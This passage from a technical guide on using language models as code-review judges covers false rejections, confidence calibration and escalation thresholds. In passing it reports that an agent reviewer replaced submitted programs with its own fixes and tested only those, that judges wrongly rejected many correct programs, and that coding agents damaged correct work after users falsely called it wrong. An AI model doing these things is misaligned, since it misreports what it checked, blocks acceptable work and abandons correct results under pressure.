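The change to the rating function deleted the two lines that handle products with no ratings. If the judge rejects the change and restores those lines, the filter upholds the rejection, because on an empty list the changed function divides by zero and the fixed one returns `None`. If the judge instead objects to the original function and replaces `if not ratings` with `if len(ratings) == 0`, the filter accepts the original, because both versions return the same result for every list.

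In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter cut average false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model. Some increase is expected because a failed fix may behave exactly like the buggy program, and the filter then accepts that program.

The effect was smaller in Farrag's rerun, which had fewer false rejections to remove. The judges had wrongly rejected correct Python programs 195 times, and the filter reversed 62 of those rejections. The false-rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the false-acceptance rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The hidden benchmark tests were unnecessary, since the examples printed in the requirement gave the same 8.6% false-rejection rate.

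Many of the rejections that the filter kept were justified. In 82 cases, the program and the fix gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of those cases. Of those 64, it supported the fix's output in 57 and the "correct" program's output in 2. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs that Farrag did not find defective.

Both studies used short functions that a program can run in isolation. In a real project, the existing tests may not cover the behavior that a change adds. The only evidence from real pull requests is indirect, because *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt inspired by the filter, not the filter itself. The prompt reduced false alarms from 2.14 to 1.92 per pull request but lowered recall from 58% to 54%. When recall had to be at least 70%, the prompt produced more false alarms than the plain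 reviewer, 4.04 against 3.18.

### Showing the judge what happened when the code ran

A team can also run the code first and give the judge the results. Farrag added to the longest prompt a list of the requirement's examples, each with the value the program returned, the expected value and whether they matched. False rejections fell by only 1.5 points, to 14.4%, and false acceptances by 0.5 points. Measured against the adjudicated labels, false rejections fell by 0.4 points, which could be chance. The judge still rejected more correct programs than with the verdict-only prompt and no results. A likely reason is that judges usually object to how a program handles inputs that the printed examples do not cover.

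Better tests can help far more. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as reviewers of changes made by coding agents. When the models received the official test results, five caught more defects and rejected fewer acceptable changes, and two judged all 122 changes correctly. Those tests also defined the right answers, so this is an upper limit that no team could reach in practice. When the system instead used automatically generated tests and a check for new coding errors, it caught 76% of defects but rejected 66% of acceptable changes.

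Organizing the evidence without checking it did not help. In an early test by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 received a structured summary of each change and of what might be missing from it. The model caught 91% of the defective changes but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

A judge that is allowed to run code may not test the program it was asked to review. Farrag let a coding agent review the HumanEval programs, and it ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and tested only the fix. The agent wrongly rejected 18.2% of the correct programs. The reviewing program should therefore run the submitted code itself and record the result before the judge proposes any change.

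### Why judges reject more

Both studies measured a change in verdicts, but neither established its cause. Jin and Chen think that asking for a fix leads the model to assume there is something to fix. Two related experiments fit this explanation. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon repeatedly told two small or older models to fix bugs in short programs. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started with correct programs and made one change at a time. It broke a working version in 29% of steps and repaired a broken one in 6%. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely told coding agents that their finished work was wrong, and the agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs.

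In both experiments, however, the prompt stated or implied that a fault existed. Jin and Chen's prompt asks for a fix only if the answer is no. Of the increase that Farrag measured, 3.4 points came from asking for an explanation alone, and only another 1.9 came from also asking for a fix.

Another possibility, which Jin and Chen raise, is that a longer prompt makes the model apply a stricter standard. A stricter judge should reject more programs, both buggy and correct. Both kinds of rejection rose in their study, where average false acceptances fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The wording of a task can have this effect. When Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, changed the framing of a search for security flaws, recall and false alarms moved by nearly equal amounts and precision hardly changed. A stricter standard could also explain why Farrag's judges found real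 defects in "correct" programs, but so could more careful reading.

Because the verdict comes before the explanation, writing the explanation is less likely to lead the model into a mistake. Only hidden reasoning before the reply could have that effect. Mahmud (2026) partly tested this in *RTLReviewBench* with three models that judged chip designs. Asking for a step-by-step analysis after the verdict tripled the length of the replies but lowered accuracy by only 1 point on average. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that putting the verdict first worked better in most of their settings.

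A long prompt does not have to increase false rejections. In their 2025 paper, Jin and Chen tried a prompt that had the judge describe what the code should do, describe what it does and compare the two, without asking for a fix. GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 14.6%. But they tested it only on correct programs, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored perfectly. A better experiment would use both correct and buggy programs, and compare the request for a fix with an equally long task that does not imply that the code is wrong.

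### Choosing what to ask for

If a program uses only the decision, for example to hold or pass a change, the verdict-only prompt is better because it catches almost the same share of bugs with fewer false alarms. If a developer will read the reply, the explanation and fix are probably worth a few more false alarms, provided bugs are not too rare. Farrag did not time any developers, so nobody has measured whether the fixes save more time than the false alarms waste.

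The prompt that asks for an explanation but no fix falls between the other two on false rejections. It is the closest of the three to a judge that answers narrow questions with a quotation and a short reason. However, these studies asked for an overall verdict, and the increase may be different for narrow questions. Farrag did not grade the explanations from this prompt, so their quality is unknown.

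False alarms do more harm when another model acts on the review. In a test by Song and colleagues on 121 software issues, a coding agent solved 61% without a review, 93% with accurate reviews and 53% with false ones. An agent acting on a review should therefore have to reproduce each reported fault before changing the code.

A two-step design might avoid most of this trade-off. The judge would first give only a verdict, and a second call would ask for a diagnosis and a fix after each rejection. In the example with 10 buggy programs, that means 100 short replies and about 13 long ones. The second call might also remove some false alarms, since 28 of the 167 false rejections that Farrag sampled a second time became acceptances. Neither study tested this design, however, and a model told that a program was rejected may assume the rejection is correct and invent a fault to justify it. A team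 that tries the design should let the second call answer "no fault found" and include correct programs in the test.

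## Obtaining a confidence figure and checking it against outcomes

Suppose the judge in the rating example gives 90% confidence in its answer that the changed code can divide by zero. That figure is useful if about nine in ten answers with the same confidence are right, but the way a model produces numbers doesn't ensure this. A team has to choose a source for the figures, compare a sample of them with known outcomes, and usually correct them.

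### Five sources of confidence

| Source | How the program gets the figure | What it needs | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | It asks the judge for a number from 0 to 100 | Any model | 1 |
| Answer token | It reads the probability of the token "yes" or "no" | A provider that returns token probabilities | 1 |
| Repeated runs | It counts how many runs agree | A judge whose answers can vary between runs | about 10 |
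| Simulated annotators | It averages the answer's probability over prompts with different labeled examples | Token probabilities and up to 25 labeled examples | up to 5 |
| Probe | It applies a small trained formula to the model's internal activity | Access to the model's internals and thousands of labeled cases | 1 |

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The prompt in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requests a whole number next to the answer and explains the scale: 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. (For a yes/no question, a random guess is 50.) Very small models do this badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time,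 whether or not they are right.

The model already computes a probability for each possible answer token, which the program can use as a confidence figure. The program rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no" so that they add to 1, which, as in constrained decoding, hides any probability the model gave to "cannot tell". If the judge reasons at length before answering, its reasoning has usually settled the answer by then, so the token's probability can be close to 1 even if a second run would reach the opposite answer. Token probabilities are also becoming less available. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), OpenAI's GPT models still return them, Anthropic's Claude models never have, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

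*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines these two sources by starting the judge's stated confidence with "0." and reading the probability of each possible next digit. If "8" has a probability of 0.7 and "6" has 0.3, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.79, where 0.85 and 0.65 are the midpoints of the ranges that begin with 0.8 and 0.6. This gives a finer figure than the round numbers that models tend to state.

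With repeated runs, the program asks the same question several times and uses the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the confidence figure. Eight "yes" answers out of ten give a confidence of 80%. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, got the best calibration from about ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. The method worked worst at a temperature of zero, presumably because the runs then hardly differ.

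Simulated annotators are a method for judgments on which people disagree, introduced by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) in *Trust or Escalate*. The team collects a few labeled examples from each of several people, say five examples from each of five. The program then puts the question to the judge five times, each time after one person's examples, and averages the probabilities. With N people, the confidence is

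c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, examples from person j)

where x is the case and y a possible answer. Suppose the five prompts give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30. The average is 0.71, so the judge answers "yes" with a confidence of 71%. If the team has only one label per example, each prompt can use a different set of examples instead of a different person's labels.

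A probe computes a confidence figure from the model's internal values. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers. Radharapu and colleagues took the list h from a middle layer at the last token of the judge's reply and computed w·h + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, cut off at 0 and 1. They fitted the weights w and the constant b on 4,000 verdicts with known outcomes, so that the result came as close as possible to 1 when the verdict was right and 0 when it was wrong. This doesn't change the judge. A probe fits only the model it was trained on, so a team may have to retrain it after every update. Teams can't use a probe with a commercial model whose provider doesn't give access to these internal values.

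A model's stated confidence and its token probability can differ for the same answer, and researchers have not settled how the two are related. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts the view that the stated number only reports the token probabilities with the view that it comes from a separate assessment of the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly on the other, so any report of calibration should name the measure it tested.

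### Measuring calibration on 200 findings

Suppose a judge has produced 200 findings and a developer has checked every one.

| Stated confidence | Findings | Right | Gap between confidence and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 0.05 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of findings in each row: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. Real judges output many different confidence figures, so evaluators usually sort them into about ten ranges, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers.

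The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right finding and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

At 90%, a right finding adds 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the top row adds 70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 = 25. The bottom row adds 55 × 0.16 + 45 × 0.36, which is also 25. The Brier score is therefore 50/200 = 0.25, the same as if the judge had stated 50% every time. Always stating 62.5%, the overall share of right findings, would have given a better Brier score of 0.234 and a calibration error of zero, but it would not help a developer decide which finding to check first.

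Calibration therefore differs from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right finding has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Giving every finding the same confidence scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the example, the right finding is at 90% and the wrong one at 60% in 0.56 × 0.60 = 33.6% of such pairs. Another 48.8% are ties, so AUROC is 0.336 + 0.244 = 0.58.

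Correcting the two figures to 70% and 55% would remove all the calibration error but lower the Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.229. The remaining 0.229 comes from right and wrong findings that share the same confidence figure, and correcting the figures cannot separate them.

Chance alone produces some calibration error, which matters when a team has few labels. If a perfectly calibrated judge made 200 findings, spread evenly over ten bins and each with about a 70% chance of being correct, its measured error would be around 0.08. A difference between 0.05 and 0.08 on a test of that size means very little.

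### How well calibrated the judges were

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three of the sources on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In each pair one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. They tested 14 models, and these are the calibration errors for five of them:

| Judge | Accuracy | Stated number | Ten runs | Answer token |
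|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Nearly all of this error is overconfidence. For 9 of the 14 models, the confidence the model stated did better than a figure derived from ten runs, even though ten runs cost ten times as much. The exceptions included DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models derived from it. The accuracies of 42% and 20% in the bottom rows are hard to interpret, because guessing between two answers is right half the time. They probably reflect in part how the test counted replies.

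Agreement between runs is a poor measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 runs per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself in at least 80% of runs on 77% of the cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step, the agreed answer was wrong in 28% of such cases. The study tested models on answering questions rather than judging work, but a judge with a fixed misconception about, say, integer division would show the same pattern.

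Radharapu and colleagues compared their probe with stated confidence figures and repeated runs on three collections of paired answers: PPE Correctness, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They had trained the probe on other items from PPE Correctness, but on none from the other two collections.

| Test and judge | Accuracy | Stated number | Ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, Llama 70B | – | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
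| PPE Correctness, Qwen 32B | – | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench, Llama 70B | 64% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench, Qwen 32B | 80% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench, Llama 70B | 89% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench, Qwen 32B | 94% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe did clearly better on the harder collections but worse on RewardBench, where it was underconfident. Stated confidence is high on every collection, so it looks well calibrated on RewardBench, where most answers are right. A low calibration error on easy work is therefore weak evidence that a judge's confidence will be lower when it is wrong on hard work. On JudgeBench, using ten runs made Llama overconfident and Qwen underconfident, so a correction that suits one judge could make another's calibration worse.

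Simulated annotators also reduced the error a good deal. When GPT-4 Turbo compared chatbot replies from the AlpacaEval benchmark, Jung and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.217 with the answer token, 0.215 with a stated number and 0.095 with simulated annotators. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, the figures were 0.196, 0.194 and 0.039. A judgment counted as right if it matched the majority of human raters. When the researchers gave the examples random labels, the error still fell to 0.113 on AlpacaEval and 0.079 on TL;DR. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging rather than from imitating particular people, so a team without several annotators can probably get much of it.

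Newer models are better at stating their confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

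| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of always stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

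The last column gives a(1 − a), the Brier score that a judge with accuracy a would get by always stating a as its confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than this baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better, and Flash-Lite did worse, although it was one of the more recent models. Flash-Lite stated a confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers. Larger models had lower Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, so a team that picks a small, cheap judge should expect worse calibration.

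The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. Hsiao added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past, and asked it to argue for "true", then for "false", and then decide. On AggreFact, a benchmark that asks whether a source supports a text, this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.038. Models from before 2025 lost some accuracy under this prompt, but newer ones did not. Hsiao could compare stated confidence with a score built from token probabilities only in the GPT family, where stated confidence had become the better measure by the GPT-5 generation.

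None of these studies includes the newest models, and most of them cover general questions or pairs of answers. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) describes calibration as underexplored in software engineering. For code or paper reviews, a stated confidence number is a sensible starting point because it takes almost no extra compute and works with any model, but the team has to measure how well calibrated that number is on their own findings.

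### Better calibration without better ranking

On JudgeBench, a team could use the probe's figures to estimate fairly accurately how often the judge was right overall, but they were almost no help in identifying which verdicts were right. The probe roughly halved Llama 70B's calibration error, from 0.145 to 0.077, but its AUROC was 0.581, against 0.580 for the stated number. With the smaller Llama 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.524, barely above chance. Simulated annotators did improve the ranking. For GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, they reached an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.642 for the answer token and 0.550 for the stated number.

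A developer who has time to check only ten of fifty findings needs confidence figures that rank the findings well, even if the numbers themselves are wrong. When a rule compares the figure with a fixed threshold or combines it with other evidence, the numbers must also match how often the findings are correct. A team should measure both ranking and calibration, and compare the Brier score with that of giving every finding the same confidence.

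### Correcting the figures with labeled cases

Recalibration replaces each raw figure with a corrected one, using cases whose outcome the team knows. The simplest method is binning, which changes 90% to 70% and 60% to 55% in the example of 200 findings. Binning can't correct a figure of 75%, because no labeled case had that figure.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve and so fills the gaps. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and has two adjustable numbers:

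corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b

Fitting the example gives a = 0.36 and b = 0.05. The curve turns 90% into 70%, 60% into 55%, and a finding stated at 75% into 61%. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme figures toward the middle, which corrects overconfidence. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that divides the log-odds by a number T and leaves out b. With T = 2, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 55%, so T alone removes most of the error.

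Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw figure should never get a lower corrected one. Suppose equal numbers of findings with stated confidences of 70%, 80% and 90% turn out to be right 60%, 75% and 71% of the time. The last two results are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 73%. It can fit any rising curve, but it also fits noise in the data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared such methods on judges' scores and found that isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, as stated confidences often do. It recommends beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling, with a safeguard against overfitting when there are enough labeled cases, and Platt scaling otherwise.

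Correcting a judge's scores can also compress the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes judges that scored diagnoses more strictly than doctors did, on a scale that ended at 5. Isotonic regression fitted to 330 expert assessments raised the scores to the right average, but because no score could exceed 5, it also pushed the scores of good and mediocre diagnoses closer together.

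The number of labels needed depends on the method. If 70 of the 100 labeled findings in a bin are right, the true share could easily be 9 percentage points higher or lower. With only 25 labeled findings, the difference could be 18 points. Five bins of 100 require 500 labels. Platt scaling uses all the labels to fit only two numbers, so it can work with far fewer, perhaps one or two hundred for a single question. The labeled cases should be a random sample of the judge's findings, because those that developers complained about are wrong more often than the rest. The team should also set some labeled cases aside to test the correction.

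Recalibration cannot add information that the judge did not supply. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that any correction that always rises with the raw figure leaves AUROC unchanged. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with ratings by workers. Recalibration brought the predicted share of acceptable items to within 0.1 percentage points of the real one, but a constant set without using the judge's scores came similarly close.

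### Using a correction on different work

A team might hope to fit a correction once, for example on reviews of Python code, and use it on everything else. Afrin and Shihab tested this idea. Thirteen judges gave a confidence that an answer was correct, for 40 answers in each of eight domains, including school mathematics, code, reading comprehension and summaries. For each ordered pair of domains, Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on 24 cases from one and tested it on 24 cases from the other. They ran 1,176 such transfers in all. The main results come from 448 of them, with eight small judges:

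| Correction | Labels from the new domain | Average change in Brier score | Transfers in which it did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another domain | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression from another domain | 0 | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling from another domain | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from the seven other domains | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from the new domain | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
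| Temperature scaling from the new domain | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

A Platt correction fitted in one domain made the confidence figures worse in a third of transfers to another. Fitting a single number to sixteen labels from the new domain worked better than any correction carried over from an old one. Simple corrections transfer better because an overconfident judge is usually overconfident in every domain, whereas the constant b in Platt scaling depends on how often answers were right in the old domain.

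The improvements look large because the small judges started with very poor scores. Their raw Brier score averaged 0.414, much worse than stating 50% every time, and the best correction brought it to about 0.243, hardly better than that constant. Corrections can do more harm to better judges. With four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a borrowed Platt correction did harm in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and a borrowed correction worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling on 16 local labels improved it by the same amount and did no harm in any transfer. The Sonnet results come from a single judge, and with 24 test cases per transfer the individual results are noisy, so only the averages deserve much trust.

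Afrin and Shihab tested whether a large difference in the judge's accuracy between the two domains predicts that a correction will fail. They found a weak correlation of 0.25, which could be due to chance, and it dropped to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. Measuring accuracy in the new domain requires labels anyway, and those labels are better used to fit a new correction.

Correcting the confidence figures can also disrupt any rules a team has based on the raw ones. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on other domains and kept accepting answers whose confidence was 50% or more, the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%. A team should therefore correct the figures before choosing its threshold.

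### When only the base rate changes

A judge's confidence becomes too high when defects become rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the team has tested it on a set in which half the items are defective. Its precision, the share of its findings that are right, is then 80%, so 80% is the correct confidence. In real work, perhaps 10% of the items are defective, and precision falls to about 31%.

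Odds make the adjustment easy for any starting figure. Divide the old odds by the odds of a defect in the test set, then multiply by the odds of a defect in the new stream:

new odds = old odds × [b₂ / (1 − b₂)] / [b₁ / (1 − b₁)]

Here b₁ is the old base rate and b₂ the new one. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. At a base rate of 50% the odds of a defect are 1, and at 10% they are 1/9, so the new odds are 4/9, which is again 31%. Answers that report no problem move the other way:

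| Base rate | Correct confidence in "there is a problem" | Correct confidence in "there is no problem" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 1% | 4% | 99.7% |

A single correction would therefore be wrong for both kinds of answer, so a team should fit a separate one for each. The shift is easy to overlook because test sets often contain as many faulty items as sound ones, like the pairs of correct and buggy programs in Jin and Chen's experiments. Confidence figures that fit such a set perfectly will be far too high for findings in everyday work.

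The formula holds only if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, and they usually change between different kinds of work. Afrin and Shihab tried a method that estimates the new base rate from unlabeled scores and uses it to adjust the confidences. It helped in a simulation where only the base rate changed, lowering the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On the real transfers, it was the only method that did worse on average than the unadjusted confidences, and it did harm in 49% of them. The adjustment is safer for moving from a balanced test set to the stream its items came from than for moving from Python code to research papers.

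When the work under review changes, fresh labels are the better remedy, and the team should label a sample of the judge's findings rather than a sample of all incoming items. At a base rate of 1%, sixteen random items will probably include no defects. In the stream with a 10% base rate, about five of sixteen findings would be real, which is enough to show that the 80% figure is much too high.

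## Setting the threshold for reporting, dismissing or escalating

Corrected confidence estimates how likely a finding is to be right, but the right response also depends on how serious the problem would be. A possible data leak deserves someone's attention even if it is only 30% likely, but a badly named variable at the same confidence probably doesn't.

### What a true report gains and a false one costs

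Let B be the benefit of reporting a real problem and C the cost of reporting one that doesn't exist, each compared with leaving the finding out. If the finding is right with probability p, reporting it gains pB and loses (1 − p)C on average. Reporting pays when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

If a false report does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does four times as much, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. Only the ratio of harm to good matters, so a team can use rough values. Setting thresholds by the consequences of errors is an old idea, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites papers on it from 1970 and 2001.

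B includes the harm that the report prevents, so it is large for serious problems. C includes the time a developer spends investigating and some loss of trust in the reviewer. That loss probably grows with each false report, so a team whose developers have begun to ignore the reviewer should raise its estimate of C.

### A middle band for a person

The program can also send a finding to a person before reporting it. Suppose that this person always decides correctly and that each check costs H. A check then gains pB − H on average, because the person passes on the real problems and discards the false ones. That is better than dismissing the finding when p is above H/B, and better than reporting it unchecked when p is below 1 − H/C. Here are two invented cases, measured in minutes of developers' time, in which a check takes 4 minutes:

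| Kind of finding | B | C | Threshold without a person | Dismiss below | Report unchecked above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear naming | 10 | 40 | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Data leak | 100 | 10 | 9% | 4% | 60% |

A naming problem with 70% confidence goes to a person, while a data leak with the same confidence goes straight to the author. If checking a naming problem took 8 minutes instead of 4, the lower and upper limits for sending one to a person would both move to 80%, so none would be sent. If the person doesn't have time to check every finding between the limits, they should start with those closest to the threshold that would apply if nobody could check, because checking those helps the most.

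The escalation band is narrower when the second opinion comes from a stronger judge, because that judge also makes mistakes. It is narrower still if both judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### Anthropic's plugin and its cut-off of 80

Anthropic's open-source code-review plugin, which is separate from the hosted Claude Code Review service, applies one default threshold to every kind of finding. According to Anthropic, five specialist reviewers work in parallel. They check the change against the project's written instructions, look for bugs, read the code's history, read comments on earlier pull requests, and verify the comments in the code. Each finding gets a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the plugin posts only those that score at least 80. Users can change the threshold by editing the command file.

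If the score were a well-calibrated probability, a cut-off of 80 would suit a team for which a false comment does four times as much harm as a true one does good. Anthropic promises far fewer false positives on its page for the plugin but gives no error rates there. A copy of Anthropic's README for the plugin describes issues that score 80 or more as "usually correct", which could mean 60% or 95%.

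It also matters what the score measures. Anthropic's page calls it confidence but doesn't define its levels. OpenSkillIndex's *Arkhe-claude-plugins code-review* describes a similar plugin from another developer, in which a small model scores each finding by these definitions:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | A false positive, or a problem that was there before the change |
| 25 | Possibly real, but the scorer could not verify it |
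| 50 | Verified, but minor |
| 75 | Very likely real, and important |
| 100 | Confirmed by direct evidence |

This rubric shows how a threshold can go wrong, though it isn't evidence of how Anthropic's plugin works. Its scale combines how likely a problem is to be real, how important it is and whether the change introduced it. A verified typo gets 50, while an important problem that is only "very likely real" gets 75, so a higher score can mean a lower chance that the problem is real. Ordinary recalibration can't fix this, because it assumes that the chance never falls as the score rises.

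A cut-off of 80 on this scale would also drop a possible data leak that the scorer could not verify, because such a finding scores only 25. With the costs in the example above, a person should look at that finding even if its chance of being real is only 5%. If the scorer uses only the five listed values, a cut-off of 80 has the same effect as a cut-off of 100, because no listed value lies between 80 and 100.

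A team can avoid these problems by having the judge return the probability and the severity in separate fields. The combination rule then looks up the threshold for that severity. The team should also label a sample of findings from above and below any default cut-off before relying on it.

### What 59 correct judgments establish

The cost rule works only if the confidence figures match outcomes. A team that doubts its figures can use them only to rank the judgments, then look for a threshold above which the judge's error rate stays below a chosen limit. The system accepts judgments above that threshold and sends the rest elsewhere.

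Suppose a team fixes the threshold before looking at any labels, then finds that the judge was right on all 59 labeled cases above it. If the judge's true error rate on such cases were 5%, the chance of getting all 59 right would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and a higher error rate would make that chance smaller. The team can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Fifty-eight cases would not be quite enough, because the chance would then be 5.1%.

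The 95% describes the method, not this particular judge. If a team used this method to test many judges whose error rates were 5% or more, it would wrongly pass fewer than one in twenty. The probability that a passing judge is good enough also depends on how good the tested judges usually are.

The judge may make some errors if the team labels more cases. These are the smallest numbers of accepted cases that give 95% confidence:

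| Errors among the accepted cases | To put the error rate below 5% | To put it below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 3 | 153 | 76 |

Only accepted cases count. If half of the judge's answers exceed the threshold, the team needs about 118 labels to get 59 accepted cases.

The calculation no longer holds if the team tries several thresholds and keeps whichever one passes, because each test adds another chance of passing a bad threshold. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% risk among the tests. With ten tests, the team then needs 104 accepted cases without an error instead of 59.

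### "Trust or Escalate" step by step

Jung and colleagues found a cheaper way to try many thresholds. In *Trust or Escalate*, presented at the ICLR 2025 conference, they combined it with a sequence of judges that runs from cheap to expensive. Their judges chose the better of two texts, and a judgment counted as right if it matched the human preference. The confidence came from simulated annotators, which average the judge's answer over prompts with different examples. The procedure has five steps:

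1. Collect a labeled set, usually 500 pairs of texts with human preferences.
2. Have the cheapest judge, Mistral-7B, compare every pair and attach a confidence.
3. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and calculate the highest error rate that the labeled cases above it leave plausible. If that rate is within the limit, lower the threshold a little and test again. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
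4. Take the labeled cases that Mistral-7B was not confident enough to judge, and repeat the tests on them with GPT-3.5 Turbo, then with GPT-4 Turbo.
5. Send each new case through the judges in the same order. If none of them is confident enough, abstain.

Testing in a fixed order makes the Bonferroni correction unnecessary across thresholds. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it first passes the earliest bad one in the sequence, so the chance of choosing one is no higher than the chance of error in a single test. Jung and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of failure overall and divided it equally among the three judges. The starting threshold must let enough cases through, since a threshold with only ten labeled cases above it would fail the test even if the judge were right on all ten.

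They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random divisions into labeled and test cases, and counted how often agreement with people reached the target. The table compares the full procedure with two simpler ways of setting a threshold for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test and target | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR), 90% agreement | Accept if confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
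| | Lowest threshold that met the target on the labeled set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | Three judges, tests in sequence | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot replies (Chatbot Arena), 85% agreement | Accept if confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| | Lowest threshold that met the target on the labeled set | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | Three judges, tests in sequence | 63.2% | 91.0% |

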